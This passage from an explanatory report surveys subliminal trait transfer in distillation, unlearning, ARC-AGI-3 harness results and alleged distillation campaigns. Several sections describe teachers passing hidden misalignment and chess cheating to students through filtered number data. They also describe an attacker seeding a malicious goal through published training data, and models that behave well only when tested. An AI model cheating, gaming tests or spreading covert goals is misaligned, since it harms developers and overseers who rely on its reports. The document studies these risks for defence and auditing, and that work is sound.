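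All of Zhao and Zhong's students had the same base model as their teachers and were trained with rank-8 LoRA. One of the model families was Llama 3.1, in which Nief and colleagues had found no subliminal learning. The two results need not conflict, since the probability of an answer can rise a great deal before the model starts giving that answer.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, looked for the trait in the data instead of the student. Their method, SALVE, searches for the system prompt that best predicts the data, because on average no prompt can predict a teacher's output better than the one that produced it. SALVE first finds a string of numbers that best predicts the data when used in place of the prompt. It then asks the model to put those numbers into words and keeps the wordings that predict the data best. On number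 sequences from animal-loving teachers, SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs.

SALVE also identified the animal from data that had hardly changed the Llama students trained on it. This suggests that the data contained the signal and that the students failed to pick it up because of how they were trained. Hu and colleagues confirmed this by varying the training. Subliminal learning occurred in Llama when they either added 16 random tokens or emojis to the system prompt or trained only the part of the network that represents individual tokens.

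Reports of transfer between different base models are harder to interpret. In one variant, phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary instructions and a filter removes any mention of its favourite country, religion or politician. The preference can still pass to other kinds of model, but Feng and colleagues note that careful readers can often find subtle traces of it in the text. If the trace is in the meaning, any model could learn it without shared weights. Feng and colleagues also saw weak transfer between base models when the training data contained only numbers.

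Choosing training data can have a similar effect to writing it. Hu and colleagues used logit-linear selection to pick 25,000 of 740,000 existing pairs of better and worse answers. They chose the pairs whose better answer a teacher model favoured most strongly when told to be evil. Training on those pairs made the teacher and four unrelated models more misaligned, although the teacher had written none of the text. Using a student model with a different origin from the teacher's therefore gives some protection against hidden signals in the teacher's own output, but not against every kind of covert influence.

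### Whether useful traits and safeguards carry over

Nothing in the theorem distinguishes good traits from bad ones, so useful abilities should be able to pass in the same way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested this, along with more complicated kinds of bad behaviour. In each case, the teacher and student came from the same Qwen model, and a filter removed anything related to the trait:

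| Trait | Data | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | Answers to ordinary instructions | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% before training |
| Answering in French if the prompt has a female name | Number sequences | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0.0% with male names |
| Trying to cheat at chess | Number sequences | Nearly 100% | 58.3% | 10.9% before training |

The chess opponent was too strong for the model to beat without tampering with the game. Student models trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher model, or from teachers that the researchers had altered at random, cheated in at most 7.3% of games. Training on number lists therefore did not cause the cheating by itself.

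A fourth test used an ability that the student couldn't have had beforehand. The researchers created a small neural network with random weights and trained a teacher on 50,000 examples to predict its outputs. They then trained a student on the teacher's word lists and answers to ordinary instructions, with all digits removed. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. The student's ability was modest, but before training, the model rarely answered in the right format.

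This last result needed the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens. A student trained only on the text learned the format but nothing useful about the function. The French rule did transfer through text alone, but this took 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000, and the student followed the rule at most 17.0% of the time. An attempt to transfer letter counting from Qwen to a Nemotron model failed, as the student got 9.5% correct and the control got 9.3%. The distillation methods in earlier sections transfer abilities far more efficiently, so subliminal learning matters mainly for traits that nobody meant to teach.

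Dubiński and colleagues also tried to reproduce the new abilities with a single steering vector. For the random network, the best vector did as well as the student on whole-number inputs like those in training. When they added 0.5 to every input, the vector explained only 11% of the variation, compared with 29% for the student. Blank and colleagues' account may be right for a simple preference, but it seems too simple to explain an ability like this one.

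The French rule is also the closest comparison here to a safeguard. A model that refuses to help with a weapon but answers other chemistry questions is following a conditional rule, like one that switches to French when it sees a female name. On prompts that called for French, the teachers nearly always followed the rule, but the students followed it on fewer than a quarter. If refusals transferred through unrelated data no better than that, a student would comply with most of the dangerous requests its teacher refuses.

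A student model can learn refusals more directly if its training text contains them, but collections of mathematics, programming and science traces contain few. A student that starts from a base model has also had no safety training. One that starts from a finished assistant may lose the effects of its safety training, just as Qwen3-8B became much worse at following instructions when Thinking Machines Lab trained it on company documents. These are arguments by analogy, and the size of the loss probably varies with the student and the data. Developers should therefore test each distilled model on the same dangerous requests as its teacher, instead of relying on the teacher's results.

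### Leaving an ability behind on purpose

Developers sometimes want a student model to inherit only some of its teacher's abilities. Unlearning methods train a model to stop showing an unwanted ability, such as explaining how to make a weapon. They often suppress the ability without removing it from the weights, so a little fine-tuning can bring it back.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), by Bruce Lee and colleagues, describes a remedy. The researchers suppressed an ability in a model, then trained a student with random starting weights on that model's outputs. The student learned the teacher's remaining behaviour but not the hidden ability, which was much harder to bring out with further training. This fits the results on shared origins, because a copy of the teacher would start with the hidden ability in its weights, while a fresh student has only the outputs to learn from.

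The drawback is the cost, because a fresh student has to learn everything else again too. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried a compromise, in which the student is a copy of the teacher with random noise added to its weights. More noise removes more of the hidden ability but takes more distillation to repair. (Hadley and Gultepe's noise strengthened the transfer of traits, but they gave the same noise to teacher and student.)

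The remedy can only work as well as the unlearning before it, because the student can learn any unwanted knowledge that the teacher's answers still reveal. Distillation also can't stop someone from using new data to teach the student the ability again. Much of the evidence comes from small models and artificial tasks, where it is easier to separate what the model should keep from what it should lose.

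### Testing a model and its origins

Subliminal learning makes ordinary safety tests less reliable. A tester may ask about the wrong trait, as with vermilion and red, or use a different system prompt from the one used in training. The form of the question also matters. Many of the Qwen students that Feng and colleagues tested answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal when answering everyday questions. Cloud and colleagues worry most about models that behave well only when they seem to be under test, because their students might learn to do the same.

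Developers can also inspect the data before training and the weights afterwards. SALVE is a promising way to inspect data, but it was much less reliable when the teacher got its trait from a steering vector instead of a system prompt. For weights, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method called weight lens, which identified the hidden trait in nearly every student tested. In some of those students, the trait would have been hard to detect from behaviour. The researchers had trained models that handle both text and images on number sequences, then used them to interpret prompts for an image generator. The generator drew the teacher's favourite animal more often, but some other traits never appeared in the pictures.

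A dataset that passes an audit may still be unsafe to use. Feng and colleagues found that the same data can have almost no effect under one training method and a strong effect under another, so they recommend that audits consider how a developer will use the data. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the study for *Nature*, told Live Science that an attacker could give a model a malicious goal, have it write useful-looking training data, and publish that data. Anyone who trained the same base model on the data might then pass the goal on to their own model.

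The journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, therefore proposes that safety evaluations examine not only behaviour but also where models and training data come from and how they were created. In practice, a developer would record which model generated each dataset, along with that model's base model and known faults. If a teacher later turns out to be misaligned, the developer can find its students, starting with those that share its base model.

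Such records would also help a developer choose a teacher, though nobody has them for text collected from the web. A teacher with a different base model from the student's is less likely to pass on hidden traits, but the experiments with Polaris-7B and Light-R1-14B suggested that a teacher with the same base model often passes on useful skills more broadly. A developer who wants those skills may have to use a teacher with the same base model and test both teacher and student more thoroughly.

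## How fast a pretrained system adapts to an unfamiliar task

Pretraining, distillation and weight copying give a model its abilities before anyone uses it. But users also bring tasks that no training set covered, such as a game with unknown rules or a company's own way of drafting contracts. How quickly a model adapts to such a task depends partly on what it inherited and partly on where it can store what it learns while doing the task.

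### Where a new lesson is kept

Suppose an accounts department gives a model an invoicing program that came out after the model's training. The model reads the manual, tries a few buttons and finds that it has to save a draft before it can add a tax code. There are several places to keep that lesson:

| Method | What it stores | Where | What disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | The text so far and the values computed from it | The context, which is the text a model can process at once | Everything, once the session ends or the text no longer fits |
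| Notes or memory | Text that the model or a program chose to save | Files outside the model | Anything nobody wrote down |
| Training on new examples | Changes to the weights | A new copy of the weights, or an adapter | The exact wording of the examples, and sometimes older abilities |

In-context learning takes effect immediately but doesn't change the model's weights, so what the model learns in one session doesn't carry over to the next. A written note can preserve the lesson if the model later finds it and interprets it correctly. The effects of training last longest, but training is slower and usually needs more than one example.

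Test-time training changes a model's weights for a single task and then usually discards the changes. Developers have used it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. If a puzzle has four example pairs, a program can hide each pair's answer in turn and have the model predict it from the other three pairs. Rotating and reflecting the grids turns these four practice problems into 32. The program trains a copy of the model on them, uses it to solve the actual puzzle, and then deletes it.

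The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC competitions, describes their results in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The 2020 winner searched through combinations of hand-written operations and solved about 20% of the private puzzles. In 2024, test-time training reached 53.5%. A team from NVIDIA won the 2025 competition, on the harder ARC-AGI-2, with 24%. The team also used test-time training, but its 4-billion-weight model had already trained on artificially generated data. Some of what looks like fast learning at test time may therefore be the last step of a much slower learning process that began earlier.

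### Why pretraining can produce a fast learner

One explanation of in-context learning is that the model isn't learning a new task at all. It works out which of the many tasks in its training text the prompt resembles. In the notation of probability,

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{task}} p(\text{answer} \mid \text{task}, \text{prompt}) \; p(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt})$$

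The last factor is the probability of each task given the prompt, and every example in the prompt changes it.

For a small case, imagine training text that contains lists of number pairs. Half the lists double the first number, 30% add two and 20% square it. The writers get 90% of answers right, and each particular wrong answer turns up 1% of the time. A prompt then gives the pair 2 → 4, followed by 3 → 9:

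| Rule | Before any example | After 2 → 4 | After 3 → 9 | Answer for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 50% | 50% | 3% | 10 |
| Add two | 30% | 30% | 2% | 7 |
| Square | 20% | 20% | 96% | 25 |

The first pair fits all three rules, so it doesn't change their relative probabilities. The second is 90 times as likely under squaring as under the others, so two examples are enough to identify the rule. A system that had to learn squaring from nothing would need far more. But a rule that starts with zero probability stays at zero even after a thousand examples.

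In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) proved that this kind of inference can arise from ordinary next-token prediction. In their setting, a hidden concept governs each training document, and a model has to infer the concept to predict the text well. Their proof covers text from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple systems that produce tokens as they move between unseen states. It holds even though a prompt of separate examples doesn't look like a training document.

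Experiments on a small artificial dataset accompanied the theory. Both transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older type, learned in context. Larger models were better at it even when their pretraining loss was no lower. The order of the examples mattered, and sometimes the models did better with no examples than with a few. Large language models have the same quirks, which is some evidence for the theory.

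Broad pretraining needn't make this inference much slower. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, cites an upper bound on the in-context error of

$$\frac{\log N}{\tau}$$

where $N$ is the number of component tasks in a simplified model and $\tau$ is the length of the context. With 1,000 tasks and a length of 100, the bound is about 0.07. With a million tasks it is about 0.14, so a thousandfold increase in variety can be offset by doubling the context.

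The explanation is less convincing for tasks that resemble nothing in training. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) points out that the inference becomes difficult when every known concept gives the examples a low probability. It also lists how a model gets its concepts from the training text as an open problem. But a new task may combine familiar parts, and a model that knows the parts could find the combination without having seen it.

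### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

In 2023 DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train an agent, called the Adaptive Agent or AdA, to learn quickly. It lived in a simulated three-dimensional world where objects could change when they touched. A task might require an object that didn't exist yet, and the agent had to find out which two others produced it. It got several trials at each task. The world was reset between trials but the agent's memory was not, so it could do better by experimenting in an early trial and using the findings in a later one.

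*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) reports how much training DeepMind gave its agent, AdA. DeepMind first trained a teacher with 76 million weights and a memory of 1,800 steps. The teacher trained for 25 billion steps on tasks from a pool of 25 billion, and an automatic curriculum favoured tasks that the agent in training could still learn from. DeepMind then trained AdA with help from the teacher's policy, much as in kickstarting. On 64 Google TPU chips, training took a week for the teacher and another four weeks for AdA, which was still improving at the end.

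The trained AdA agent could adapt to unfamiliar tasks within a few trials, about as quickly as human players, without any change to its weights. Training it to do this took five weeks on 64 chips. AdA learned from simulated tasks and another agent, which shows that quick adaptation does not have to come from human text. However, the unfamiliar tasks came from the same simulated world as its training tasks, with the same physics and the same kinds of rules, so AdA was adapting within a family of tasks it knew well.

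### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a harder test because its designers tried to make each game unlike the others and unlike existing video games. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the games as having no instructions, rules or stated goals. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The easy first level serves as a tutorial. Later levels combine its mechanics with new ones, so players need to remember what they learned earlier.

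There are 25 public games and two hidden sets of 55 games each. *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in the public games. ARC Prize uses one of the hidden sets, the semi-private set, to test commercial models. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they saw it. The frequent claim that people solve 100% of the games is true in this sense, but many testers failed some games. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% under the benchmark's own scoring rules.

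Those rules reward economy. For each level, ARC Prize counts the actions $a$ that the model used and compares them with a human baseline $h$, roughly the median among the people who finished the level. Thinking and tool use don't count as actions. The level's score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\; (h/a)^2\right)$$

The paper's text gives 115% as the maximum, but its printed formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%. An unfinished level scores zero. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The final result is the average over all games.

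Suppose people need 10, 20 and 30 actions for the first three levels of a five-level game. A model needs 10, 40 and 100, then fails on level 4. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.09, and its score for the game is

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.25 + 3 \times 0.09}{1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5} \approx 12\%$$

If it had matched people on all three levels, it would have scored 40%. A low score can therefore mean that a model worked out none of the game, or that it worked out half of it slowly.

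### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the program that connects a model to the game. It passes on each new grid, collects the model's move and controls how much of the earlier session stays in the model's input.

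ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's model, and carries forward the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and when the session gets long, it replaces the older part with a summary, which OpenAI calls compaction. Astra's scores on the semi-private games were:

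| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The weights are the same in both columns, so the gap must come from how the harness handles what the model learns during the session. OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Bigio and Sanders explain in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind the moves, so it had to work out the game again at each turn.

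The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the session exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so the session could hold at most 42 grids at one character per cell. A person needs about 50 actions for the sixth level of one public game. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction instead of dropping messages raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to a sixth.

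In terms of the earlier table, the Standard harness makes a model rely much more on notes, while the adapter lets it keep more of its context. Astra's notes were very good. It invented a compact shorthand for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. But the notes evidently left out much of what it had worked out.

Lost reasoning can't be the full explanation, though. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points to the bottom row, where Astra scores 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none. At that setting, there should be little private reasoning to preserve. Perhaps the older moves and grids, or their summary, help most. Separate runs with only one of the two features would help settle this.

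TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many people did at Astra's launch, because Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol. The adapter does not give every model a high score, since Sol had the same two features in OpenAI's test and scored only 38.3% on the easier public set.

The Standard result is better for comparing companies, but the adapter result seems more relevant to how fast a system adapts in use. OpenAI uses both features in its own products, and a human player remembers her reasoning from one move to the next.

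### What the scores do and don't establish

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after models could finish the games. It now concludes that Astra has passed human parity on this measure. In a statement on OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called this a step change in how efficiently a model learns to handle new environments.

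The system is economical only in the number of actions it takes. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, and had said at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove it. The games are less messy than most real work. ARC Prize notes that they are small, closed and deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same effect, and that there is always a fixed way to win.

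It is harder to tell how new the games were to Astra. Only ARC Prize and a few partners are supposed to have the hidden games, but a developer could train a model on millions of similar ones. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with the earlier puzzles, by accident or on purpose. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 called the number 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches the benchmark's usual colour code, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. ARC Prize tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard, but its analysis of Astra doesn't cover which games Astra had practised on. If Astra had practised on many similar games, its result would look more like AdA's fast adaptation within a well-practised family of tasks.

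Scores on the public games are much weaker evidence. ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. Before the launch, it paid researchers to build harnesses around three of the games and then tried the harnesses on the others. With one harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game and stayed at 0.0% on another. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, claims 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own harness, but without a test on hidden games, it is hard to know how much of that performance would carry over to them.

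The low scores in March may have had causes other than slow learning. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five text games that copy the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games but have no grids. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official test, took an average of 29 steps per level on these games, compared with 47 for people. The researchers call this a crude comparison, and five games is a very small sample. But the result suggests that some models could already infer rules in few steps when they didn't have to interpret a grid.

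### Notes from one attempt to the next

An agent that saves its findings can start its next attempt further ahead. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for predicting patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened. Saved code is a more exact memory than a prose note because the agent can run it in another session without interpreting it.

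Agno, another maker of agent software, reports that notes written by a stronger model raised a smaller model's score on the public games from 37.33 to 96.42, at a third of the cost. If the notes describe the same games, they amount to a walkthrough, and the smaller model has learned little about how to play a new game. That may not matter to a company, since most of its work consists of tasks someone there has done before.

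### Longer work

An ARC-AGI-3 game takes a person about 20 minutes at most. OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, has 108 office workflows that a model carries out on a real desktop, and the median workflow takes a person about 1.6 hours. According to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the workflows are difficult because they require long chains of steps across several applications, including specialised software, and the final state is checked in detail.

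Results on such tasks can vary widely with the scoring method. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) explains the two usual measures. Binary accuracy counts only the tasks on which a model gets full marks, while partial accuracy averages the marks. If a workflow has ten independent checks and a model passes each 90% of the time, its partial score averages 90%, but it completes only about 35% of workflows. Binary accuracy is more useful to an employer who needs correct invoices, and partial accuracy is better for tracking a model's progress.

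The tools an agent can use matter as much here as on ARC-AGI-3. The main official baselines mostly use only the mouse and keyboard. LongHorizon-Harness also lets the agent run shell commands, and its tests used the same Qwen model configuration as the agent, the simulated user and the automatic evaluator. Its scores therefore aren't directly comparable with the official ones.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists the kinds of failure that OSWorld 2.0 was built to analyse: losing track of constraints or information found earlier, missing a hidden state of the computer, and not checking the result. At least the first is a failure to retain a lesson, and the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses also differed in whether they retained lessons. But OSWorld 2.0 provides little evidence about learning on the job, because an average over 108 workflows doesn't show whether an agent would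 process the hundredth invoice faster than the first, as a new employee would.

### The dispute over learning from experience

In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguished two ways AI might come to do most jobs. Developers could train a system on each task separately, or they could train it broadly so that it learns general skills and can then pick up new tasks with little or no specific practice. He expected the second way to matter most for jobs like running a company, where each attempt takes years, so nobody can collect millions of them. His main precedent is humans, who learn mathematics and management even though evolution never selected them for either.

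The ARC-AGI-3 results favour Ngo's second way, at least for short tasks. Hernandez and colleagues found an early sign of the same thing when they measured effective data transferred for Python. The foundation was more sceptical in March 2026, writing that models reason well only in domains where they have enough knowledge and where their answers could be checked exactly during training. Astra's success on unfamiliar games weakens that view but doesn't refute it, because games with a clear win are easy to check and a developer can generate them in bulk, neither of which is true of running a company.

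Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, raised a more basic objection in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that language models learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world. He said they have no goal that would make one outcome better than another, so they have nothing to learn from when they act. On this view, training on more text would not overcome the limits of imitation.

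The stronger form of this objection is hard to reconcile with Astra's performance. Doing well on ARC-AGI-3 requires predicting what a move will do and noticing when the prediction fails, and Astra wrote a program to do this. But Astra's performance doesn't show that imitation alone is enough. OpenAI trains its models to reason before they answer, which goes beyond copying text, and ARC Prize reports that base models without such reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. AdA's speed also came mostly from RL. The evidence better fits the weaker claim that imitation supplies the knowledge and that a system needs some practice at solving problems to turn that knowledge into quick learning.

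Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a narrower complaint to Patel a few weeks after Sutton. He said that a user can't tell a model something and expect it to remember, and that models have nothing like the process, perhaps during sleep, by which people turn a day's experience into lasting knowledge. ARC-AGI-3 hardly tests this ability, which is called continual learning. Playing a game doesn't change Astra's weights, so unless someone saves the session or the notes, Astra would start the same game tomorrow with no memory of having played it.

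The argument that long contexts and good notes will do instead may hold for the invoicing program, whose quirks fit on a page. It is less plausible for skills that people find hard to put into words, and the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% shows how much even an excellent note-taker can lose within a single game.

The other approach is to train the weights regularly on what the model has encountered in use. Self-distillation could move the day's notes from the prompt into the weights, and in Thinking Machines Lab's test with company documents, it restored most of the older skills that training on the documents had damaged. But Tang and Yang found that the usual form of on-policy distillation transfers new facts poorly. So far, models don't retain what they learn through the fast methods, and the methods with lasting effects are slow and also lose some knowledge or skills.

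## How fast an ability spreads between systems and companies

Once one system has learned an ability, other systems can often acquire it with much less training. The company that owns the first system can copy its weights or distil it with full access to its output probabilities. A rival company usually has access only to the system's answers.

### Discovering once and copying many times

In the Qwen team's comparison of RL and on-policy distillation, RL took 17,920 GPU hours and distillation took 1,800. Suppose ten systems need the same ability. If each discovers it through RL, the total is

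$$10 \times 17{,}920 = 179{,}200 \text{ GPU hours}$$

If one system discovers it and teaches the other nine, the total is

$$17{,}920 + 9 \times 1{,}800 = 34{,}120 \text{ GPU hours}$$

or about a fifth as much. With 100 systems the share falls to 11%. It can't fall below 10%, because each copy costs a tenth as much as a discovery.

Copying also saves time. On 100 processors, the discovery would take about seven and a half days and each copy would take 18 hours. If the nine students trained at the same time, each on its own 100 processors, all ten systems would have the ability a little over eight days after the first one started training.

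These totals are only an illustration. They assume that the system that made the discovery can teach the others, but the Qwen team's teacher was a separate, larger model, and the 1,800 hours don't include its training. Systems with identical networks would save even more, because copying the finished weights takes almost no computation. A rival company would usually save less, because the 1,800-hour method needs the teacher's probabilities, which the owner can hide.

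The saving also depends on how many systems need the same skill. If ten systems each need a different skill, there is nothing to copy and the total goes back to 179,200 hours. If all ten need all ten skills, each skill still has to be discovered once, but the other 90 cases can be copies. The total is then 341,200 hours instead of 1,792,000, again about a fifth.

### The accusations against Chinese companies

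Commercial developers tend to want the same skills, especially programming and the use of software tools. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of copying these skills from Claude. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three companies generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

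Anthropic says it linked each campaign to a company with high confidence, using network addresses, information attached to the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other firms. Its most detailed account is of MiniMax's campaign, which Anthropic detected before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A company can therefore start collecting answers from a new model within a day of its release, although turning them into a finished product takes much longer.

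In a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives eleven days before Anthropic's post, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories. Taipei Times (2026) reported this from a copy that Bloomberg News had reviewed. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI wrote that Chinese developers had begun by collecting reasoning traces and now combined generated data with large-scale cleaning and further training on which answers were better. On the day of OpenAI's letter, Google reported a campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to try to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

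In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu AI) as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. The US agencies say that the six extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. They also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data.

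The advisory's dates and its list of models can't both be right. The agencies say that DeepSeek used 12 American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But according to release dates compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, after the period the agencies give. DeepSeek had already released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, or a longer period.

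### Responses from China and Washington

DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about OpenAI's letter, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. DeepSeek's researchers had said earlier they hadn't deliberately put synthetic data into the pretraining text for R1's base model. That statement doesn't cover the later stages of training, where reasoning traces would be most useful.

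What is publicly known of the Chinese government's position comes mainly from a Reuters investigation, which The Straits Times published as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. At a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, American officials warned that some collection of model outputs could amount to theft of intellectual property. According to one American official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection of their outputs.

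OpenAI and Anthropic object to distillation because their terms of use restrict customers from training competing models on their outputs, though distillation isn't illegal in itself. Computer Weekly reports their complaint alongside accusations that the American companies trained their own models on other people's work without permission. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books.

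Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that sanctions would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft. But Washington's measures in November were about chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Four days later, the Commerce Department blacklisted Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over its ties to a cloud company under investigation for diverting chips, according to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*. Alibaba says the listing is a mistake.

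### How much of the copiers' ability this explains

Anthropic observed accounts, prompts and their timing, and inferred the purpose from the pattern. That seems reasonable when thousands of similar prompts cover one narrow skill. Anthropic could not observe how much the Chinese models improved as a result, so that is a further inference. The agencies say they base their claim that distillation is the "core" of the companies' strategy on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale shows that the companies thought the data was worth having, but even a lot of data can make only a modest difference.

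Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, tried to estimate the effect in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He assumed that each exchange had 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. The table applies this assumption to Anthropic's figures and compares the results with known training sets, whose sizes come from RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*:

| Data | Prompts or exchanges | Tokens |
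|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (2023) | 52,000 | About 10 million |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | About 1 million | About 500 million |
| OpenThoughts3 (2025) | 1.2 million | About 10 billion |
| DeepSeek's alleged use of Claude | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot's alleged use | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax's alleged use | 13 million | 130–325 billion |

DeepSeek's alleged use of Claude was small, and Lambert expected it to have a negligible effect on the company's next model. DeepSeek's own R1 had supplied 800,000 samples for the student models described earlier, more than five times the number of exchanges DeepSeek allegedly had with Claude. The other two companies' alleged use was substantial. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thought ten times that would be a reasonable amount to use.

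The token counts could easily be several times too high or too low, because Anthropic didn't publish the length of the exchanges. A single task may also take dozens of exchanges, for example when a model fixes a program by running commands and reading the results. If the average were 50 per task, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would contain only 260,000 tasks. On the other hand, Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected on its own models, so the real totals may be higher.

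Even an exact count of the training data wouldn't show how much a model's ability improved. A Qwen model improved a great deal after training on just 920 of R1's solutions, while Thinking Machines Lab found that each further gain of the same size took more data than the last. A few thousand examples of an unfamiliar skill might therefore matter more than billions of tokens of ordinary programming. Similarly, in a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says he thinks distillation helps most when a developer enters a new field, such as research-level physics, and needs some good answers to start from. The developer still has to do a lot of filtering and RL afterwards.

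Lambert thinks distillation helps Chinese developers but isn't a crucial factor, and that it matters less as RL makes up more of training. RL trains a model on its own attempts, so another company's answers can't replace most of that computation. He also points out that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. For example, Guha and colleagues found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1.

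The agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but Lambert thinks the timing makes it likely that Fable 5 had no effect on the model. Both could be partly right if Moonshot collected the data too late to use much of it, but neither side has published evidence that settles this.

An American official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models is narrowing, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All of these sources have some interest in the answer. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Lambert has built open models with data generated by other models.

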